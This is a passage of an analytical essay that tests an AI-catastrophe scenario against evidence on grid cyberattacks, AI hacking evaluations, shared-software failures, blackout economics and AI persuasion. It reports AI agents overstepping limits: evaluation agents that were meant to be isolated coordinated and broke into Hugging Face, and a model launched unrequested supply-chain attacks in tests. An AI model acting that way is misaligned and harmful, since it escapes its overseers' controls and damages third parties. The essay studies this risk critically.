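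Grids that do not share a frequency are even more isolated from one another. North America alone has several, none synchronized with Europe's. Engineers generally connect such grids with direct current, whose flow they can control, so a falling frequency on one side does not drag down the other. Continental Europe's grid, however, has alternating-current lines to Morocco and Turkey, so a failure there could in principle affect three continents. That would still fall far short of the continent-wide blackouts Kasirzadeh describes, with billions of people in darkness.

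An attacker who wanted her outcome would have to start a separate collapse in each grid, which means doing all of the following:

- gaining control of equipment at many companies that use different systems, and remaining undetected in all of them until a chosen moment
- disconnecting enough generators or lines in each grid to start a cascade despite the automatic defences
- preventing operators from restarting the grids, including by hand.

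A 6% loss was enough to cause the Iberian blackout, but the Spanish grid was already unstable that day, with voltage varying noticeably from 10:30. To black out three continents with losses that small, an attacker would need several grids to be weak at once, and their weak hours do not coincide. When Spain lost power at midday, it was early morning in New York and evening in Tokyo.

### Could the scenario's botnets cut the power?

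Kasirzadeh does not explain how the attack in Link 1 cuts off electricity. The only mechanism she offers is in the background conditions, where botnets of hacked household devices launch distributed denial-of-service attacks on national power grids.

A flood of traffic could make a power company's website unavailable or interrupt its contact with a remote site, but it cannot open a circuit breaker. Generators and protective devices respond to local measurements, and they keep doing so when the link to the control room fails.

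In December 2025, attackers wrecked communication and control equipment at the grid connections of more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The network operator could no longer control these sites remotely, but they continued to produce electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. A flood of traffic would have caused a similar loss of contact, but only until the traffic stopped.

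Flooding can still hamper the response to an outage with another cause. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers who had cut the power by other means also jammed a customer call centre with telephone calls so that people could not report the outage, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal reference work by a NATO-accredited research centre. Losing information can also be dangerous when a grid is already in trouble. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, and the official US-Canadian investigation found that its operators did not realize their lines were failing. A botnet could therefore be a one-way amplifier of a blackout, but it is unlikely to trigger one.

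Household equipment can affect a grid more directly through the electricity it produces or uses. As the voltage rose in Spain, generators smaller than one megawatt also disconnected, including household solar panels, according to one inverter manufacturer's report to the investigators. A scenario in which attackers controlled millions of such devices would be more credible than the MISTER scenario, in which they send traffic from refrigerators.

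### What attacks on power systems have achieved

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The attacks began within 30 minutes of one another and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to the US agency CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which attributes the attacks to Russian state actors. The attackers also erased files and disabled equipment, apparently to delay repairs. They had begun studying the companies' systems about six months earlier, and the outage lasted several hours, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of an industry report. Staff restored power by switching to manual control and operating the substations on site, but all three companies still had to run under constraints afterwards.

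A year later, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, part of Kyiv and the surrounding area lost power. The national grid company, Ukrenergo, at first only suspected a cyberattack. *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack* (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017) reported the company's confirmation a month later. The loss was about a fifth of the city's consumption at that hour, according to the news agency UNIAN. Ukrenergo's engineers again switched to manual operation. They began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter, according to a post by the company's acting head cited in IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

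The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was more ambitious but cut off no households. It came during a spell of cold and snowstorms. Besides the wind and solar farms, its targets included a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attackers had been inside the plant's network for a long time and had accounts that let them move freely. When they tried to activate software that would have destroyed the plant's data, a security program on its computers blocked it.

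CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, reports that on the same day attackers also shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 residents. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the heating stayed on. The intruders had exploited a mistake in the configuration of a private mobile network. CERT Polska's surveys showed that the same mistake was common in Poland, and it believes the configuration is widely used in other countries too. Power companies that buy different equipment may therefore still share a weakness that lets an attacker reuse one method in many places.

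These cases were far smaller than the scenario. Even if each Ukrainian customer was a household of several people, a blackout affecting billions would reach thousands of times more people than the 2015 attack did. None of the three attacks started a cascade through a national grid. The recoveries were quick, although later attackers might do more physical damage. Large transformers are built to order and take many months to replace, so a grid that lost several of them would not recover overnight. If neighbouring grids had also failed, they could not supply power from outside, as happened at Hernani, and every operator would depend on its own black-start plants.

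### What AI adds

Much of the difficulty of attacking many grids is the labour required. The attackers who hit Ukraine's grid needed about half a year to learn the systems of a few companies, and a campaign on three continents would mean repeating that work for every target. AI agents that could do this work cheaply and in parallel would remove an important constraint, and evidence from 2026 suggests they are becoming able to do some of it.

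The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. In May the Institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, that version also completed a shorter simulation of an attack on industrial controls, which no model had finished before.

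As the Institute itself pointed out, these simulated ranges are easier to attack than a real network. Nobody was defending them, and the models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The industrial simulation also has one fixed design, whereas real substations contain equipment of many makes, some of it decades old. Taking over a simulated controller is evidence that a model can reach the point at which the Ukrainian intruders began opening breakers. It does not show whether the grid's automatic defences would contain the damage, or how long the outage would last once engineers drove to the substations.

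In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a rating consistent with the British tests. Under the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Axios reported that the company restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers. The rating is the developer's own judgement about software in general, and no one has shown the model successfully attacking a power grid.

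An incident in July 2026 is more relevant to how such attacks might begin. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Like Kasirzadeh's "agentic" botnets of 2040, they coordinated against a real target without any person telling them to. But Hugging Face is an internet company, so the agents had no substations or similar equipment to operate.

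In late September 2026, The Next Web reported on newer British tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier to reach its customers. Of the capabilities measured so far, this is the most relevant to a blackout across three continents, because grid operators on different continents may buy software from the same companies. One breach at a shared supplier could let an attacker into many networks, although the attacker would still have to work out how to cause a cascade in each grid.

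### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Bales sets aside some benefits of AI, including the possibility that it will strengthen cyber defence more than attack. A test of how likely Link 1 is must include that possibility.

Owners can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws, and they can look first, with full access to the code and permission to test it. Defenders also get more than one chance. In Poland, the attackers had access to the large plant for a long time, but a program that recognized destructive software stopped them at the last step. An attack on three continents would be especially vulnerable to detection because it would have to stay secret at hundreds of sites for months. A discovery at one site could warn all the others, and organizations like CERT Polska publish such warnings as part of their job.

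The opposing argument is that repairs are slow. Power stations run for years between shutdowns, and their control equipment may be too old to update, so an owner can know about a flaw long before being able to fix it. AI that finds flaws faster makes that interval more dangerous. Smaller plants also have fewer specialists to act on a defensive tool's findings. The investigation of the smaller Polish plant took more than three months, during which other operators with the same weakness did not know how the intruders had entered.

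AI probably favours defenders at large, well-staffed operators and attackers at small, neglected ones. Link 1 requires blacking out whole continents, so attackers would have to succeed against the large operators as well. AI therefore makes local and regional outages more likely before it makes a simultaneous collapse of several grids likely. The scenario is set in 2040, though, and tests from 2026 don't show how capable attackers or defenders could be by then.

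### Shared software and the failures in Link 4

Link 4 does not need an attacker, because the crisis itself magnifies small AI errors. Engineers call a version of this problem distributional shift, in which a system performs worse in conditions unlike those it learned from. It is reasonable to expect this of AI that learned from normal markets and then has to operate in a crash. But Link 4 can disable whole sectors only if many systems fail together. If their errors were independent, hospitals in different cities would fail at different times and could help one another.

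One way this could happen, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), is that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. The clearest example so far involved ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program many large organizations run on their Windows computers to detect intruders. The update made the program read memory it should not have touched, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was worldwide because airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centres relied on them. Computers that were switched off when the update went out were unaffected, as were those running Apple or Linux systems.

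CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not receive the correction because they could no longer start properly. Technicians had to restart many of them individually by hand and delete the faulty file. Recovery took longer than restarting the whole Spanish grid, with about 97% of the affected installed copies of the program back online by 25 July, six days after the update, and about 99% by 29 July.

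The outage supports the claim that software can fail in many sectors and countries at once, but it does not support Kasirzadeh's explanation of how such failures happen, because nothing unusual was happening that morning and the same mistake reached every machine. The outage also shows a trade-off for defenders. The program that stopped the attack on the Polish heating plant was the same kind of software as Falcon. Such software works best when its maker can update every copy quickly, which is also what let one bad file do so much damage.

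Advanced AI could follow either pattern. Many organizations use a model that runs in its developer's data centres, so a fault there could reach all of them at once, but the developer could also restore the previous version for everyone in one step, without visiting any machines. Repair would be harder where organizations had already acted on wrong outputs, for example by changing patients' prescriptions, or where the faulty model was installed on devices that no longer started.

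The Iberian blackout is better evidence for Kasirzadeh's idea that small faults add up, even though AI had no known part in it. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause. Many generators had protective settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, and some conventional plants did not control voltage as required. Operators had to switch voltage-control equipment by hand, and 42% of its capacity was still unconnected a minute before the collapse. These shortcomings had been tolerable on other days. The panel called the combination a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026, for Euronews). The blackout stayed within one sector and one region, and engineers elsewhere could help from working grids.

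The order of events in MISTER also weakens Link 4. In the Spanish survey, 55.5% of respondents listed working telephones among the things they had missed most, and 26.3% listed the internet. Communications had failed because the power was out. On a blacked-out continent, much of the AI that is supposed to malfunction in Link 4 would be off, except where backup generators kept it running. The link therefore adds most in places that still have electricity, where AI systems would be working with missing or distorted data from blacked-out regions. AI malfunctions might matter more as a cause of the initial crisis. Bales includes blackouts and hospital shutdowns among the accidents that flawed AI could cause, and a fault in widely shared grid software could trigger the crisis without an attack.

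## Would blackouts bring down economies already strained by AI?

Suppose that an attack or a software fault did black out several continents at once. In Link 2 of MISTER, economies and financial markets then crash. Kasirzadeh gives this step only two sentences, but they rest on her longer account of the economy of 2040. Together the two passages contain three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

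- Long blackouts cause very large economic losses.
- AI trading makes financial markets fragile.
- Mass job loss leaves economies unable to absorb a shock.

### What a long blackout costs

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, estimates the cost of a long outage. In its main scenario, described as improbable but technically possible, a cyberattack damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. Fifteen states and Washington DC lose power, cutting off 93 million people and 32% of the country's economic production. Engineers restore power to about half of the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Two harsher variants assume slower repairs, and the harshest also doubles the number of damaged generators.

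| Variant | Weeks until 90% of the area has power | Average days without power | Direct losses | US output lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 3.8 | $61bn | $243bn |
| Longer | 3 | 8.1 | $130bn | $544bn |
| Extreme | 4 | 13.8 | $223bn | $1,024bn |

For these figures, the researchers assumed that while an area is without power, its exports stop completely and its consumption and labour productivity fall by half. In the standard variant, the affected area has 29.5% of the US population and is without power for 3.78 days of a 91-day quarter. National consumption over the quarter therefore falls by 0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78/91, or 0.61%. The researchers added a drop in market confidence of 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the variant, and entered these shocks into a macroeconomic model from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.

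US output was about $18 trillion in 2015, so even the extreme variant costs less than 6% of one year's production, spread over five years. Output returns to its previous level before the end of the third year. Indirect losses, such as those of a factory elsewhere that runs out of parts, are several times larger than direct losses and grow faster as the outage lengthens. But the total loss per day without power rises only from about $64 billion in the standard variant to $74 billion in the extreme one. The results show no threshold beyond which the economy breaks down. This is weaker evidence against such a threshold than it seems, because models of this type generally assume that an economy returns to its long-run path.

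The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario covers whole continents. If an entire country lost power for as long as the blacked-out region does in the extreme variant, consumption would fall by 7.6% over the quarter under the same rule (0.5 × 13.8/91). US output fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020, when Covid closed much of the economy, and regained its earlier level within about a year with the help of enormous government spending. On these assumptions, a continental blackout lasting weeks would cause a severe recession rather than a collapse.

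The assumptions are probably too mild for Kasirzadeh's case. In the Lloyd's scenario, 35 other states still have working factories, ports and power companies, and some businesses are expected to move there if the outage lasts. In MISTER there might be nowhere nearby to move to. Halving consumption is also a better approximation for a few days than for a month, because households can go a month without buying furniture but not without water. The Lloyd's narrative describes people who cannot pay because the cash machines are off, mobile networks that fail once their batteries and fuel run out, and water pumps that stop.

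The estimates also bear on the financial half of Link 2. Finance and insurance account for only $1.8 billion of the $61 billion in direct losses in the standard variant, compared with $14.4 billion for wholesale and retail trade. Blackouts would therefore hurt markets more by making investors expect losses in other sectors than by interrupting banks' work.

### How trading programs crashed a market in 2010

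In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, markets are already fragile before the blackouts. AI trading systems react to signals at unprecedented speed and amplify one another's moves. She expects the effects to go beyond flash crashes, in which prices suddenly collapse and recover within minutes, to what she calls "cascade failures", in which the systems interact to produce new patterns of instability.

The best-documented flash crash happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

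1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
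3. Other buyers withdrew. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the contract lost more than 5% of its value.
4. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise.
5. In the market for individual shares, many firms' systems had stopped trading because the price moves looked abnormal. With few genuine offers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

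The second step is a reinforcing loop, and a five-second pause was enough to break it. US prosecutors gave a different account from the regulators' in 2015, when they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which made other traders think many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. Researchers disagree about how much he and the mutual fund each contributed, but his case is a small precedent for Kasirzadeh's idea that manipulation can destabilize a market.

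The speed of the recovery is the main reason to doubt that a flash crash could do lasting damage. Nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell, so traders who noticed the low prices had good reason to buy. A blackout across three continents would cause real losses, which would discourage buying and keep prices low whether or not AI had made the fall steeper.

Financial authorities worry more about similarity between AI systems than about their speed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that institutions relying on the same models and data might trade and lend in increasingly similar ways, which would amplify stress. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025, and added that a trading system might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to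 make them more likely. During the 2010 flash crash, automated traders still took opposite sides of trades for a while. If most of them followed similar models, they might all try to sell at once and find no buyers.

These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements. In October 2025 the Board reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked much of the data they needed. No major crash is known to have started with the newer kind of AI model.

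### How authorities interrupt a financial crash

The pause of 2010 is an example of a balancing response. The US adopted rules for halting the whole stock market after the October 1987 crash. They weren't triggered on 6 May 2010, and regulators later lowered the thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. These rules halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread. A halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, but it doesn't provide cash to anyone who has run out.

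A central bank acting as lender of last resort supplies cash by lending to sound institutions when nobody else will. Some central banks also buy assets in an emergency. In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply. Pension funds that had borrowed against these bonds had to post more collateral, so they sold bonds to raise money, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds over about two weeks, and this cycle of selling stopped.

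Authorities have also used both tools after a physical disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US stock exchanges stayed closed until 17 September. On 12 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had about $45 billion in emergency loans to banks outstanding, compared with a tiny fraction of that normally. Share prices fell by about 7% on the day the exchanges reopened, but the financial system kept working. In MISTER's blackout, many exchanges would presumably close too. Shareholders might face large losses later, but programs could not sell shares while the exchanges were closed.

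Kasirzadeh does not say what central banks do in her scenario, but its divided world economy would make their work harder. By 2040 the world has split into a Western bloc led by the United States and an Asian one centred on China, each with its own technology and financial system, and competing digital currencies have undermined the dollar. In 2008 and 2020 the Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, which passed them on to their own banks. If the blocs refused to help each other, the response to a crash in either would be weaker. A multi-continent blackout would also test whether the payment systems through which central banks lend could run on backup power for weeks.

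### Forty per cent of jobs by 2040

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation eliminates nearly 40% of jobs and few new ones replace them, because AI systems handle their own maintenance and even creative development. Governments propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes leave it inadequate.

Losing 40% of existing jobs over 15 years means losing about 3.3% of the remaining jobs each year, which is not unusual. US private employers cut more than seven million jobs in a typical quarter by closing or shrinking workplaces, and they usually create about as many elsewhere. The claim is alarming because it assumes that new jobs will not replace the lost ones. Unemployment could then exceed the roughly 25% that the United States reached in the Great Depression, and the economy of 2040 would be in a historic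 crisis before any attack on the grid.

In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The gap may be an early sign of wider job losses, since employers can more easily stop hiring beginners than dismiss experienced staff. To affect 40% of all jobs, though, the losses would have to spread to older workers and most other occupations.

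The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey. If the share kept growing by six percentage points a year, nearly every firm would use AI by 2040. Kasirzadeh's assumption that AI is used throughout the economy is therefore reasonable, but the survey counts a firm that uses AI to draft letters the same as one that has replaced half its staff.

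### A rival story in which nobody attacks the grid

Another scenario, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), explains much more explicitly how job loss could lead to economic crisis. It is written as a financial memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Citrini, an investment research firm, presents it as a scenario, not a prediction.

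The crisis begins when companies use better AI agents to replace office workers. Profits rise, and the companies spend part of the savings on more AI. Dismissed workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy AI to cut their own costs. In one of the memo's examples, a software company charges its customers for each employee who uses its product. When its customers cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licences, and the software company then dismisses workers too.

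Office workers matter so much in the scenario because they hold about half of US jobs and account for roughly three-quarters of discretionary consumer spending. Many who lose their jobs move into lower-paid work, where they push down other people's wages. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Lenders begin to doubt seemingly safe loans in the $13 trillion mortgage market, and software companies that borrowed against their subscription revenue default. Citrini Research calls the process a "feedback loop with no natural brake". The stock market crashes in November 2027.

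The memo itself caused some market turmoil. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described that week's fall in share prices as perhaps the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. According to a comment in a LessWrong thread also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, American Express fell by 7.2% and Mastercard by 5.8% on one day, while the S&P 500 fell by 1%. Both companies do badly in the memo. The story moved their share prices without any new information about either company, which gives some support to the idea that markets are easily unsettled. These falls are not evidence about AI trading, because people read the story too.

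### Does the spiral have a brake?

Economists and traders replied within days, and the blog post *The Convergence Problem* lists several responses. Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, and Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story". Mike Konczal examined the distribution of income in formal macroeconomic models.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the most detailed reply, from Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight objects that job advertisements for software engineers, who should have been among the first to lose work, were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before. He adds that new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Replacing office workers on a large scale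 would also require far more computing power than firms use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Firms would keep workers wherever computing cost more than their labour, which would be a balancing response inside Citrini's loop.

Citrini assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper despite the demand, so this disagreement depends on whether the supply of chips and electricity can grow faster than their use. Flight's other main argument, which does not depend on supply, is that higher productivity lowers costs, which lets people buy more, and that the profits go to somebody who spends, invests or pays tax on them. He argues that the spiral would work as described only if labour income collapsed while the owners of capital spent none of their gains.

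Citrini's own example supports part of this objection. A company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, but AI suppliers receive only half of it and the company keeps the rest, despite the memo's statement that every dollar saved on staff went into AI. If, to use invented numbers, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 40, consumer spending falls by $15 million, not by the full $27 million that the workers used to spend. Some of the unspent money may also pay for new buildings and machines. The loop can exist without the extreme assumption that Flight attributes to it, but it is weaker than Citrini suggests and might die out.

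A milder possibility is that output per person grows while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. The economist Robert Allen named that period the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. According to Lichtenberg, analysts at the Bank of America Institute noted in February 2026 that recent US productivity gains had gone largely to profits while labour's share of output fell. A similar pause could leave many households poor for decades without the overall economy shrinking. It would resemble Kasirzadeh's unequal world of 2040 more than Citrini's crash.

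The government could also interrupt the spiral. On LessWrong, one commenter asked why the Federal Reserve could not simply create money and give it to people. Others replied that it could, but that it might do too little or act too late. They argued that governments would have to tax capital more heavily as wages shrink, and that politicians might not agree to this. Both this scenario and Kasirzadeh's, in which basic income fails, depend on that political obstacle, because a government that reliably replaced lost incomes would prevent much of the damage that job loss does to demand.

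### What Link 2 requires

Link 2 needs only one of Kasirzadeh's three claims, the one about long blackouts. Weeks without electricity across a continent would stop much of production and trade, and share prices would fall, even if programs never traded shares and everybody had a job. Without long blackouts, automated trading and unemployment might still cause an economic crisis like Citrini's, but a cyberattack would have no part in it, so it would not be the sequence Kasirzadeh describes.

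The argument therefore depends on how long the outage lasts, and this is its weakest part so far. Spain and Portugal had almost all of their power back within a day. The Lloyd's losses come from an outage that takes two to four weeks to repair, because the attack has physically damaged generators and engineers hesitate to restart others until they know what caused the damage. Kasirzadeh does not say how long her blackouts last or what they break.

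Fragile markets could make a crash steeper and spread it to places that still had power, especially if central banks could not or would not lend. Job loss would matter most after the crash, because households without savings could not get through a month without pay, and governments with less tax revenue could not support them as generously as many did in 2020. A recession that might last a year in an economy like that of 2026 could last much longer, with more people out of work when the unrest of Link 3 begins.

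Automation would also raise the initial loss directly. Lloyd's assumes that labour productivity falls by half during a blackout, which allows for people who can work without power. Suppose that by 2040 machines do 40% of all work and stop entirely when the power fails, while people do the rest and lose half their output. Production would fall by 70% instead of 50%. The machines could resume as soon as power returned, provided their owners had not gone bankrupt.

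## Would manipulation and lost trust turn a crisis into lasting unrest?

In Link 3 of MISTER, economic losses and failing services set off protests and riots in many places, and years of disinformation and distrust stop governments from restoring order. AI contributes to this only if it can change people's minds, it reaches enough people to shift public opinion, those shifts lower trust, and low trust turns an emergency into lasting disorder. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because each can be true without the next. A persuasive AI system may have no audience, people may change their minds about a tax without trusting their neighbours any less, and people who distrust their government may still behave well in a blackout.

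### How well AI persuades

Evidence for the first claim is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes.

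The researchers tried to give the human persuaders every advantage. One group had come through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, many of these debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against it.

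| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up, so a propagandist using such a system would lose little persuasive power by lying.

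The effects faded, however. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the comparison group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

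These results concern paid volunteers discussing ordinary policy questions with strangers. They do not show that AI could make people hate a neighbouring group or believe that their government caused a blackout. The researchers add that although the AI was more persuasive than strangers, it may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. That limit could disappear by 2040 if the AI is an assistant that someone has relied on for years.

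### From one conversation to a whole public

If a campaign held one such conversation with a tenth of a country's adults, and the effects matched those in the experiments, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points immediately and some months later would still be 0.2 points from where it started. The immediate shift could decide a close election held that week, but it is far from the ruined public debate in the MISTER scenario. Rival campaigns with the same tools would also partly cancel each other out.

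Kasirzadeh assumes much heavier exposure. In her 2040 scenario, assistants and recommendation systems constantly pressure people, adapt to each person's reactions, and use each success to make the next attempt easier. It is unknown whether repeated conversations add up in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question for future research. The answer matters more to MISTER than the size of a single conversation's effect. If every effect fades as quickly as these did, a propagandist must keep talking to people just to maintain the change in their views.

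Recent elections have seen many deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings, but little measurable effect from them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) lists seven places where people had used deepfakes to try to influence voters: India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, Slovakia, Taiwan and the United States. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) describes a phone call that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged them not to vote in the primary. Biden won easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name.

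Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes during the 2024 British general election and 11 across that year's European and French elections, and found no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that half were not meant to deceive and that people could have made many of the rest cheaply without AI.

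A study of an earlier campaign measured influence more directly than a count of fakes can. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 Americans repeatedly during the 2016 election and identified which of them could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the people most exposed were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

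These findings are reassuring about fake images and posts, which people glance at and scroll past, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots. In a study by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), chatbots talked to voters before national elections and shifted opponents' support for a candidate by about 4 points out of 100 in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters by 2026. These reports show that the technique is in use, but not that it has changed any votes.

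Suspected manipulation can disrupt politics even when nobody knows whether it worked. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The number of votes the campaign moved remains unclear. Many of his supporters concluded that the state had stolen the election, and some clashed with police when officials barred him from the rerun. Romania held the new vote in May 2025, and the loser eventually conceded. The episode damaged trust in the state, mostly because of the official response, but it did not lead to lasting disorder.

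### When people doubt real evidence

Fakes could also lower trust without convincing anybody. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called one version of this the "liar's dividend". When any recording might be fake, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake and hope to be believed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem in probability. A voter sees a recording that an automatic detector has passed as genuine. How likely is it to be fake anyway? Let p be the share of recordings that she believes to be fake, s the chance that the detector catches a fake, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a genuine one. The fakes that get through make up p(1 − s) of all recordings and the genuine ones (1 − p)(1 − f), so the probability is

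p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A hypothetical detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If a voter thinks that 10% of recordings are fake, she should put the chance that an unflagged recording is fake at about 2%. If she thinks that half are fake, the chance rises to 17%. Someone who falsely dismisses a genuine recording as fake therefore benefits from a general belief that fakes are common, even if they are rare. Campaigns that warn people about deepfakes may strengthen that belief.

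One remedy is for cameras and publishers to attach a digital signature that forgers cannot copy. A genuine signed recording leaves no room for denial, but unsigned ones become more suspect. If 90% of genuine recordings carried a signature and 10% of all recordings were fake, an unsigned recording that passed the same detector would have a 19% chance of being fake, up from 2% without signatures. People would then have more reason to doubt a bystander who filmed a real event on an old phone that cannot sign recordings.

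Experimental evidence that voters reason this way is mixed. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing. These false claims worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. They also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, so politicians can benefit from such lies without causing the wider loss of trust that MISTER requires.

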